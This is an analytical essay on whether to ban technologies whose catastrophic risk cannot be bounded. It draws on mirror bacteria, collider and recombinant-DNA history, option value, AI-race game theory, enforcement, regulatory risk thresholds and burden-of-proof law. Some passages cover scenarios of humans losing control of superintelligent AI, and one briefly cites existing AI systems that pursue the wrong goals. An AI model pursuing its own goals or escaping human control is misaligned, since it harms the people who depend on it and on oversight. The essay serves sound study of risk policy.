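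A direct worst-case experiment is also impossible, because someone would have to make the organism first. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might become impossible as soon as someone succeeds. They therefore think that rules that adapt as evidence comes in, roughly the approach the National Institutes of Health took to recombinant DNA, would offer little protection.

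Researchers can still test parts of the argument. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The evidence that immune systems would miss them is weaker, partly because some of the sugars that immune systems use to recognise cells already vary in handedness between species. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed experiments that would help settle this without bringing mirror life closer. If immune systems could cope with mirror bacteria, the worst scenario would be much less plausible, though that alone wouldn't bound the harm to ecosystems.

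The decisions so far have mostly been statements and funding policies. Several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July Kalra and colleagues urged the United States to commit publicly to never developing it and to start work on legislation and treaties.

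Despite this broad agreement, there is little law. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies hadn't declared a moratorium. He thinks a ban on work aimed directly at mirror life should be uncontroversial, and that the hard part is deciding which earlier steps to forbid. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe finds that many of the people involved think it is too early to act but can't say what signs would show it is time. Even in November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) was still introducing policymakers to the basic facts and to "emerging" policy discussions.

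The restraint on creating mirror organisms is voluntary and has required very little sacrifice. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) knew of no group trying to create one, although American, European and Chinese funders had supported related projects, some as recently as 2019.

### When a bound made a difference

| Case | What people did before they had a bound | Had nature run a similar test? | Could people test the worst case safely? |
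|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic test | Carried on | No | No |
| Brookhaven | Carried on | Partly | No |
| Large Hadron Collider | Carried on | Yes, in dense stars | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Stopped some work for seven months, then restricted it | Partly | Yes, for some combinations |
| Mirror bacteria | Gave up a distant goal | No | No |

Evidence of safety helped to lift an existing restriction only in the case of recombinant DNA. Colliders were never banned, so their safety reviews served to prevent a ban. In 1945, the argument that a nuclear explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere served the same purpose within the Manhattan Project.

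People accepted the lack of a bound as a reason to stop when they would give up little by stopping, or would stop only briefly. Stopping was harder for the bomb project, which had cost about $2 billion and whose leaders were fighting a war, and for Brookhaven, which had an almost finished machine. Mirror bacteria are a distant prospect that few people want. An economist would expect this pattern, but reluctance to give up something already built would probably produce it too.

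Evidence from nature made a bound most persuasive when the natural version of the experiment was at least as dangerous as the human one. White dwarfs met that standard, but the Moon fell slightly short. Having several arguments also helped when they could fail independently, as in 1945 with the calculation of energy losses and the argument from the size of the bomb required.

Independent reviewers were scarce. Konopinski and Teller worked for the bomb project, Busza was waiting to use the collider, and the National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research it was regulating. Kent is the clearest case of an outsider changing a safety assessment. He did not dispute most of the reviewers' physics, but he found a mistake in what they said about their numbers. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* proposes giving one team the job of arguing that an experiment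 is safe and another the job of finding flaws. According to the paper, physicists normally ignore an idea that has only a 1% chance of being right, but a 1% chance of error is alarming when the question is whether an experiment could end the world. A second team would have a reason to pursue the ideas that the first one ignores.

### What these cases cannot show

In four of the five cases, the feared work has gone ahead without disaster. This is weak evidence that the people involved judged the risk correctly, partly because no one would have survived to read about the first bomb or the colliders if the worst had happened. The number of cases is also small. If each such decision had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, four in a row would still turn out well about 66% of the time. By the reasoning used for the safety valve, four good outcomes show with 95% confidence only that such decisions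 end in disaster less than about 53% of the time.

We also cannot know what would have happened without the reassurance. Compton claimed he would have stopped the test, but he said so fourteen years later and gave a figure that nobody can trace.

The cases are also famous ones, in which somebody raised an alarm early and experts answered it in public or left a record. Other cases might suggest something different. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* mentions another pause that scientists imposed on themselves, after they found ways to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. New American policies on such research followed, and people still argue about its safety. It is harder to find projects that researchers quietly dropped because they couldn't show they were safe, or dangers that nobody suspected, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Manufacturers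 had sold chlorofluorocarbons for more than forty years, without anyone thinking to ask for a bound on the harm, before two chemists worked out the danger in 1974.

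## Whether prohibition carries comparable risks of its own

The paralysis objection defeats a ban only if the ban is at least roughly as dangerous as the activity it forbids. That depends on how much harm the ban could do and whether people could recover from it.

### What a ban could cost

The most obvious harm of a ban is that people go without the technology's benefits. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the economic and welfare losses from delaying advanced AI "recoverable and finite". That is right about income, since a society that starts growing faster ten years late reaches the same income ten years late, but wrong about patients who die waiting for a cure. Their deaths should be counted among a ban's harms, but they aren't a catastrophe in the sense used here, because a ban on a new medicine leaves death rates where they already are.

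A ban could also leave people exposed to a catastrophe that the technology would have prevented. Suppose advanced AI would remove a 0.1% annual risk of a civilisation-ending pandemic. A ten-year moratorium would then add about one percentage point to the total risk, which is small compared with a 10% risk from AI itself, but a thousand-year ban would add about 63 points. Nobody knows how much AI would reduce pandemic risk, and it might even increase it, since AI could also help someone design the virus.

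A pause also does not remove all the danger from the technology. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of using existing ones. A pause stops the danger of building stronger models while it lasts, but the danger from existing models continues.

A ban that some developers evade could be more dangerous than no ban. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects to build general AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, a careless developer's system would carry a 20% risk, and each developer is equally likely to finish first. Without a ban, the overall risk is 12.5%. If only the careful developer obeys a ban and the careless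 one eventually finishes, the risk rises to 20%.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the ban, which gives governments new powers and may lead to war.

| Cost of a ban | Could society recover? | What its size depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed cures and growth | Yes, though people who die in the meantime can't | How long the ban lasts |
| A catastrophe the technology would have prevented | No | The annual risk and the length of the ban |
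| A careless developer evades the ban | No, if the system causes the catastrophe | Who obeys, and whether others can check |
| Governments abuse their new powers | Usually, though it may take decades | How intrusive the inspections are |
| War over enforcement | Not from a large nuclear war | Whether the states that refuse have nuclear weapons |

Three of these risks could lead to harm as irreversible as the harm the ban is meant to prevent. Two of the three, evasion and war, depend mainly on who takes part in the ban.

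### What waiting is worth

A moratorium keeps a choice open, and economists can calculate what that is worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions about developing natural areas. People who wait to build on wild land can still build later, knowing more, but they can't restore the land once they have built on it. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

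For example, suppose a technology will bring $10 trillion in each of two decades if it is safe, and will cause a catastrophe costing $100 trillion if it isn't. Nobody can withdraw it after launch. A government can launch it now or wait a decade, by which time researchers will have found out whether it is safe. If the chance that it is dangerous is 10%, launching now is worth

0.9 × $20 trillion − 0.1 × $100 trillion = $8 trillion,

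while waiting is worth 0.9 × $10 trillion = $9 trillion, because the government gives up a decade of benefits but never launches a dangerous system. The table leaves out discounting.

| Chance that it is dangerous | Launch now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| 10% | $8 trillion | $9 trillion | $0 |
| 20% | −$4 trillion | $8 trillion | $0 |

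The information is worth the difference between the last two columns, which is $5 trillion, $9 trillion and $8 trillion. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that this value is never negative, and that a decision-maker who ignores the prospect of learning will undervalue waiting. They also warn against confusing the value of the information with the net advantage of waiting. At 5%, the information is worth $5 trillion, but the government should still launch at once because the decade of benefits lost by waiting is worth more.

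If the risk is 20%, the government should refuse to launch even if it expects to learn nothing. So the option-value argument matters most for intermediate risks, where launching looks worthwhile now but might not once more is known.

### When the value disappears

Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, points out that the option to wait is worth nothing unless the decision is irreversible and new information will arrive. An investor who can get all his money back should invest first and withdraw if the news is bad. If researchers learn nothing during the moratorium, a government facing a 10% risk gives up $8 trillion by waiting.

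The value also shrinks if the ban is hard to lift. Suppose the ban has a probability *q* of staying in place even after researchers show that the technology is safe. At a 10% risk, waiting is then worth (1 − *q*) × $9 trillion, which falls below $8 trillion once *q* exceeds about 11%. At a 20% risk, waiting is still better however high *q* is. Economists have found the same problem in environmental policy. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites Charles Kolstad's observation that a society that has invested in pollution control can't quickly undo the investment if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which makes early precaution less attractive in his model.

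Bans can end when the evidence changes. The National Institutes of Health, for example, began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA less than three years after it issued them. A treaty on superintelligence might be harder to undo, because research teams would disperse, inspectors would have jobs to protect, and the public might stay frightened after scientists had changed their minds.

How much people learn by waiting depends on where the evidence comes from. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the Californian coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. Biologists, by contrast, can study a region's plants for useful medicines without anyone developing the land. The case for some development is stronger if only development can produce the information. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning and favours a limit on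 the pace of development that regulators adjust as evidence comes in. It calls the 2023 open letter for a pause on large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems did no significant harm and researchers learned a great deal from them. This is a fair point about what would have been lost in a pause, but a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never materialises.

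Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the danger from superintelligence. Gan works through a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. To keep the monthly risk below a fixed limit, researchers must make the final model about 57 times safer, which means halving the danger nearly six times. At the assumed rate of progress, each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. The schedule allows 30 months before a rival might catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. One plan, which requires productivity somewhat above that minimum, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five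 years.

Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning can weaken the case for early precaution. They model a product whose harmful residue may build up over time. If consumers expect to know more later, they can expect to manage the danger better, so they worry less now. But they also face a more variable future, which makes prudent people consume less now. For the standard utility functions, the prospect of learning reduces present consumption only if relative risk aversion (the number that Jones calls γ) is below 1. When it is 0.5, the prospect of good information cuts present consumption from 10 units to 4, or to less than 2 if nobody can remove the residue faster than it decays. When it is 2 and people can remove the residue faster than it decays, the same prospect raises present consumption.

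Irreversibility alone always favours restraint in this model, but the other effects can outweigh it. That is why Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, say the prescription to act early has "a weak economic basis". This warning probably matters less for an all-or-nothing launch than for a pollutant that people can use in varying amounts.

### Rivals who share the disaster

The analysis so far assumes that a single government decides for everyone. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is a global problem. Both difficulties apply to superintelligence, and several recent papers examine them.

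Tan models two powers racing to deploy advanced AI. Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, a safe system is worth $20 trillion to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other, and a catastrophe costs each of them $100 trillion. (The figures are invented, but the formulas are Tan's.) With no rival, a country should deploy if

(1 − *q*) × 20 − *q* × 100 > 1,

where *q* is now the probability of catastrophe. That holds whenever *q* is below about 16%. With a rival who will deploy otherwise, the country compares going first with going second. The catastrophe costs it $100 trillion in both cases, so that term cancels, leaving

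(1 − *q*) × 20 > 1,

which holds up to 95%. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", where each side deploys although it expects to lose by it. Someone who counted both countries' losses would stop at about 9%. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, a country without a rival would accept a risk of only about 2%, but racing countries would still accept 95%.

The result assumes that if one country holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that doesn't strike first survives. A joint ban that both sides could verify would also make holding back safe, so the cancellation is an argument only against a unilateral pause. Tan is still sceptical of voluntary pauses, because they don't reduce the prize for winning, and warns that monitoring could start a last-minute rush if one side saw the other about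 to finish. Tan proposes sharing the winnings. In this example, the loser would have to receive about 47% of the prize to bring the acceptable risk down to 9%.

Racers may also overestimate the value of winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question Tan's assumption that the winner could completely dominate the loser.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful result. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe costs *C*. The paper fixes the risk at 15% if a racing state wins and at zero if a pausing state does, then works out how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing pays. For evenly matched states, under the settings most favourable to racing that it illustrates, its formulas give these chances:

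| What the states do | Chance of catastrophe | First state's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 15% | 50% |
| First state pauses, rival races | 12% | 18% |
| Both pause | 0% | 50% |

If the rival pauses, the first state could raise its chance of winning to 82% by racing. It does better to pause if

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) < 0.5,

which holds when *C* is above about 1.6, so a catastrophe has to be only 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, *C* must exceed about 8.9, because pausing alone lowers the risk by only three percentage points and costs the state most of its chance of winning.

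Between those two values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing even if the other holds back, so trust would not lead either side to pause.

The model makes a moratorium look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that even if both states pause, one of them will still build superintelligence, with no risk at all. A real moratorium might produce neither the technology nor the knowledge to make it safe. But the difference between pausing alone and pausing together doesn't depend on that assumption. A state that adopts a ban alone still faces most of the danger and also risks defeat, while a verified joint ban removes much more of the danger and roughly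 preserves the balance between the states. Critics who cite the risks of falling behind are mostly describing a unilateral ban, but most proposed treaties are for a joint one.

More competitors make a joint ban harder but more valuable. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two competing laboratories put 11% of their resources into research that makes AI more capable, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the model's maximum. If each laboratory fully accounted for the harm to the others, the chance of catastrophe would still be 33%. Removing the contest for the prize would lower it to 12%, which supports Tan's emphasis on sharing the winnings.

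Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States races China to superintelligence, it may lose the race, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of the system. A race would push states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and each side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. War is therefore a risk with or without a ban, since a government might attack to enforce one or to stop a rival from winning the race. Rendall and colleagues offer no formal model, so they give no payoffs or critical probability.

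They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and think American warnings could persuade it to start. But they doubt that states would accept the monitoring a moratorium needs. They put more hope in shared safety research, since no country wants its rival to lose control of such a system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

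### Rogue states

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that fear would discourage governments from evading a ban. They point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them, which they attribute to its leaders not wanting to die. In their view, governments that understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to build it. They want a coalition of major powers to deter any leader who disagreed, by treating an attempt to build it as a threat to their own survival and being ready to use force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

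This reply works if governments agree that disaster is nearly certain. It is much weaker if they support the ban only because nobody can bound the risk, since some government will then think the risk is low. In the example based on Tan's model, a country that had no rival and put the risk at 5% would expect to gain $13 trillion by deploying. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might take such a gamble.

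The nuclear precedent also offers limited reassurance. People reasonably count the past eighty years as a success because none of the nine states with nuclear weapons has started a nuclear war, but a ban on superintelligence would fail the first time anyone built a dangerous system. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seemed harmless. They note, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

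Coalition pressure could probably stop smaller states from developing advanced AI, at least while it requires huge data centres. If the United States or China refused to join the ban, enforcing it by force could itself cause a catastrophe, and nobody can show that the probability of this is below 1%. Someone who accepts premise 3 with a threshold that low would therefore have to oppose using force against a nuclear power, even to uphold the ban.

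### Government power

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a ban would give governments dangerous new powers. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they point out that governments already ban technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. The treaty they want would bind governments as well as companies, so no state could build the banned AI for itself. Because the most advanced AI still needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, inspectors could monitor data centres without monitoring ordinary people.

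This is a good answer for a ban that starts soon and lasts a few years. Power may become far more concentrated without a ban than with one. Rendall and colleagues think that whoever controlled a superintelligent system could use it to make a dictatorship permanent, in the United States as well as in China.

A long ban is different because computing methods keep improving. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop if nobody restricts research on chips and algorithms. MIRI estimates in its draft treaty that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years, and a training run that takes 10^24 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^19. A good graphics card, at roughly 10^14 operations a second, could finish it in about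 two days.

To prevent that, governments would have to control what researchers study and publish, or monitor ordinary computers. Controlling research is a much greater power than inspecting data centres, and monitoring people's own computers would be greater still. Voters could take either power back later, but by then they would find it much harder to tell whether the ban was still working.

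## How low is low enough, and who has to prove it

A government that accepts premise 3 still has to set a value for *t*. It also has to decide whether developers must show that the risk is below that value or regulators must show that the risk is above it. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and food have made both decisions many times, though never for a danger that threatened everyone at once.

### The limits regulators use

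| Danger | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that could destroy an aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour |
| Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Plant-year |
| Prompt death of an average neighbour in an American reactor accident | About 1 in 2 million | Year |
| Death of a British worker at work | 1 in 1,000 | Year |
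| An accident at a British industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Year |
| Cancer from certain American food additives | 1 in 1 million | Lifetime |

The aviation figure comes from *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the British nuclear figures, and Adler gives the American figures for reactors and additives. The other two figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

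The units matter as much as the numbers. A one-in-a-million risk over a 70-year lifetime is only about 1 in 70 million a year. Or suppose a government borrowed the aviation figure and allowed an AI system one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A single copy running all year would carry a risk of about 1 in 114,000. Ten thousand copies would run for 87.6 million hours, and the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be

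1 − (1 − 10^−9)^87,600,000 ≈ 8%.

The aviation limit also applies to each kind of failure separately, and a failure counts as "catastrophic" if it would kill as few as two people. In addition to the numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

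Britain uses two risk limits. Above the upper one, an operator has to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Below the lower one, following established good practice is usually enough. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told operators of hazardous chemical sites to ask what more they could do and why they hadn't done it. They could reject a measure as too expensive only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance valued each death avoided at about £1.65 million and mentioned a suggestion that the cost need not exceed ten times the benefit. A measure expected to prevent a tenth of a death is then worth £165,000, but an operator close to the upper risk limit might have to spend £1.65 million on it.

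Under such a rule, an AI developer would have to keep reducing the risk even after getting just below the limit. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would be worth about £13 billion, even before applying any multiple.

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators mainly set limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying another industry, or comparing costs and benefits. Most seem to have copied, which may be why so many use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, limits range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. British regulators accept 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators reject even 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

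Britain's limit on the risk of an accident that kills 50 people comes from a decision about one cluster of industrial plants, at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the plants, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive based its general limit on that decision, and warns that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam.

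### From one death to everyone's

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as very low for an individual. If all eight billion people faced that risk independently, it would kill about 8,000 of them each year, in addition to the more than 60 million who die anyway. If the risk came instead from a single event that would kill everyone, it would kill nobody in most years, but there would be a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing all eight billion.

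Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. But the joint risk is worse, because people can look for the cause of 8,000 separate deaths and remove it, while after an extinction nobody is left to do so and nobody is born later. A limit on individual risk doesn't account for this difference.

HSE's limit for large accidents is a better starting point. The ALARP guidance extends it by keeping the number of deaths multiplied by the annual frequency constant. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 gives 0.01, so for eight billion deaths the limit would be

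0.01 / (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.25 × 10^−12,

or about 1 in 800 billion a year. This treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as no worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one each. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths instead, the limit would be below 1 in 10^20.

Kent derived a similarly tiny figure for colliders from British policy on nuclear waste. Such calculations show how strict a regulator would have to be to treat extinction consistently with smaller accidents, but they are a poor guide to *t*. HSE meant its limit for a single industrial site, and extending it to other activities ignores how much larger their benefits might be. A government that applied a limit of 1 in 800 billion to everything would have to forbid most large undertakings, probably including an enforced ban on AI.

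### Proposed limits for AI

Stuart Russell, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, also reasons from existing limits. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he says that if a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

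Those figures are lenient by the standard Russell starts from, though they sound extreme. Extinction is far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown, yet his limit is only 10 to 100 times stricter. If it applies to each year, it allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths annually, which is 800 to 8,000 times more than the extended HSE limit would. His starting point is also open to question. Tegmark, making the same comparison, said a reactor company must show less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Applying Russell's factor of 10 to 100 to that figure would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

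Russell adds that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This fits a risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a higher estimate from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. That is about 1% a year, or one million to ten million times Russell's limits. Anyone who accepts such an estimate doesn't need to settle the exact limit, because the risk would still exceed Russell's limits if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

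Other proposals come from asking what AI is worth, and they are far more permissive.

| Source of the limit | Acceptable chance of extinction | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, if AI only speeds up growth | 4.9% | One decision |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | AI development as a whole |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Apparently each year |
| HSE's limit, extended to everyone | 1 in 800 billion | Each year |

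Most of the gap comes from differences in the benefits at stake. Aaronson and Jones weigh the risk against a very large benefit, whereas Russell borrows a figure from an industry that produces electricity, which people can get in other ways. Anyone arguing for a limit near Russell's therefore has to explain why the larger benefit shouldn't count for more, perhaps because people could still have it later.

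Koessler and colleagues propose no figure. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set one, but that for now a risk limit should only inform decisions, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. They want companies to rely mainly on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and to use a risk limit to decide where those levels should be. Someone who accepts premise 3 would instead conclude from the same unreliability that nobody should get permission until the estimates improve. The drawback of the more flexible approach is that, without a regulator, the company makes the final judgement.

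At present, companies mostly judge for themselves whether the risk is low enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers usually use capability thresholds instead of a stated limit on risk. Many also consider only how much risk a new model adds compared with the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after 25 releases can be almost eleven times what it was, even though every release passed. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, so the risk can't gradually increase.

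*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company promised to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level but didn't define that level. According to the evaluation, the company will operate with some tolerance anyway, so it would do better to state it.

### Drugs, benzene and food dyes

Drug approval is the nearest everyday equivalent of premise 3. Since 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, American law has required manufacturers to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, and the regulator doesn't have to prove harm. Russell asked for the same arrangement in a statement to a US Senate forum, saying developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems meet the required standard. Häggström agrees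 and adds that they should do so before deployment.

But drug regulators demand only a modest bound. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the 3/*n* rule shows only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients. Regulators can accept this because they weigh the risk against the benefit to patients and can withdraw the drug later. An AI regulator who adopted the same burden of proof but could not correct mistakes later would need a much stricter standard.

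The US Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the regulator instead in its Benzene decision of 1980. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency reasoned that nobody had shown any level of exposure to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. The court struck down the new limit. Four justices held that the agency first had to show that the existing exposure more likely than not posed a *significant* risk. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't count as significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well.

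The opinion didn't require certainty, and it allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions. In 1987 OSHA estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and it imposed the limit of 1 part per million. That risk was nearly a hundred times the opinion's example of a significant risk, but workers had to bear it for seven years while the agency collected its proof. Adler reports that OSHA still doesn't regulate workplace carcinogens whose lifetime risk is substantially below 1 in 1,000.

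The Benzene approach favours the activity when no one can bound its risk. A regulator who wanted to stop the development of superintelligence would have to show that the danger was significant, and most of her evidence would be expert judgement. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, thinks such evidence should be enough. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that experts can estimate the parts of the danger from related events, such as AI systems that already pursue the wrong goals and species that people have driven extinct. He accepts that the benefits of AI might still outweigh the harms, but he denies that regulators must wait for a precise figure. His argument answers the demand for precision but doesn't settle how much weight a court should give to estimates that differ a hundredfold.

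American food law contains a rule that sets no threshold for acceptable risk. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, and Congress added a matching clause for colourings in 1960. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to approve two cosmetic dyes despite the colouring clause, because it estimated their lifetime cancer risks at 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause made no exception for trivial risks. If all 240 million Americans had faced the smaller risk, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01.

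The clause has lasted mainly where it is easy to obey. When the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress kept it on sale. Chemists could detect ever smaller traces of pesticide, so in 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and required "reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. Colourings are easier to give up, and in January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval for the food dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in people.

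The Delaney Clause allows less risk than premise 3 does, but it applies only after somebody has found that a substance causes cancer. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) explains that the burden of proof is only one of the things that determine how strong a precautionary rule is. The kind of evidence required, the severity of the harm and the force of the remedy also matter.

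### The Pfizer judgment

European judges took a position between these extremes in 2002. Four years earlier, the European Union had banned several antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, fearing that bacteria would become resistant to the drugs and infect people. Its scientific advisers thought the evidence against one of them, virginiamycin, was insufficient, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued.

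The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It said that authorities can't demand zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product is completely harmless. They also can't act on a purely hypothetical danger, but they may act when the available scientific data adequately support the existence of a risk, even if nobody has yet demonstrated how likely or serious it is. Political authorities must decide how much risk society should accept.

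This standard gives premise 1 the content it needs. It would exclude Manson's far-fetched catastrophes, such as the war that a fertiliser shortage might start. It might well cover superintelligence, since researchers can describe how control could fail and point to misbehaviour in existing systems. But the court decided only that the European Union *may* act on such evidence, whereas premise 3 is that governments *should*. The court also set no figure. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* says that disputes about precaution are often about how strong the evidence must be, and recommends deciding that case by case. It counts the antibiotics ban as precautionary, though late.

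### Duties that already exist

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three law professors, argues that states already have a duty to act on the danger of extinction from AI. It argues first that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a state from dealing with a grave threat. Second, it argues that the human right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as to refrain from killing them. Together, these two obligations would require governments to regulate AI even though scientists disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

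The first step is the weaker one. International courts have been cautious about the legal status of precaution, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it had become general law. Even if both steps succeed, they establish a duty to reduce the danger but no value for *t*. A state could claim to have met that duty with inspections and safety standards, so the argument supports regulation much more clearly than a ban.

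The American states that have legislated on the most advanced AI haven't set an acceptable probability of catastrophe either. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't limit how probable such an event may be. Developers describe their own thresholds, and the law mainly holds them to what they have published.

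### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump a canal bridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked almost none of the eight billion people a dangerous model might kill. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell made a similar complaint at a summit in New Delhi, where he likened the companies' race to Russian roulette.

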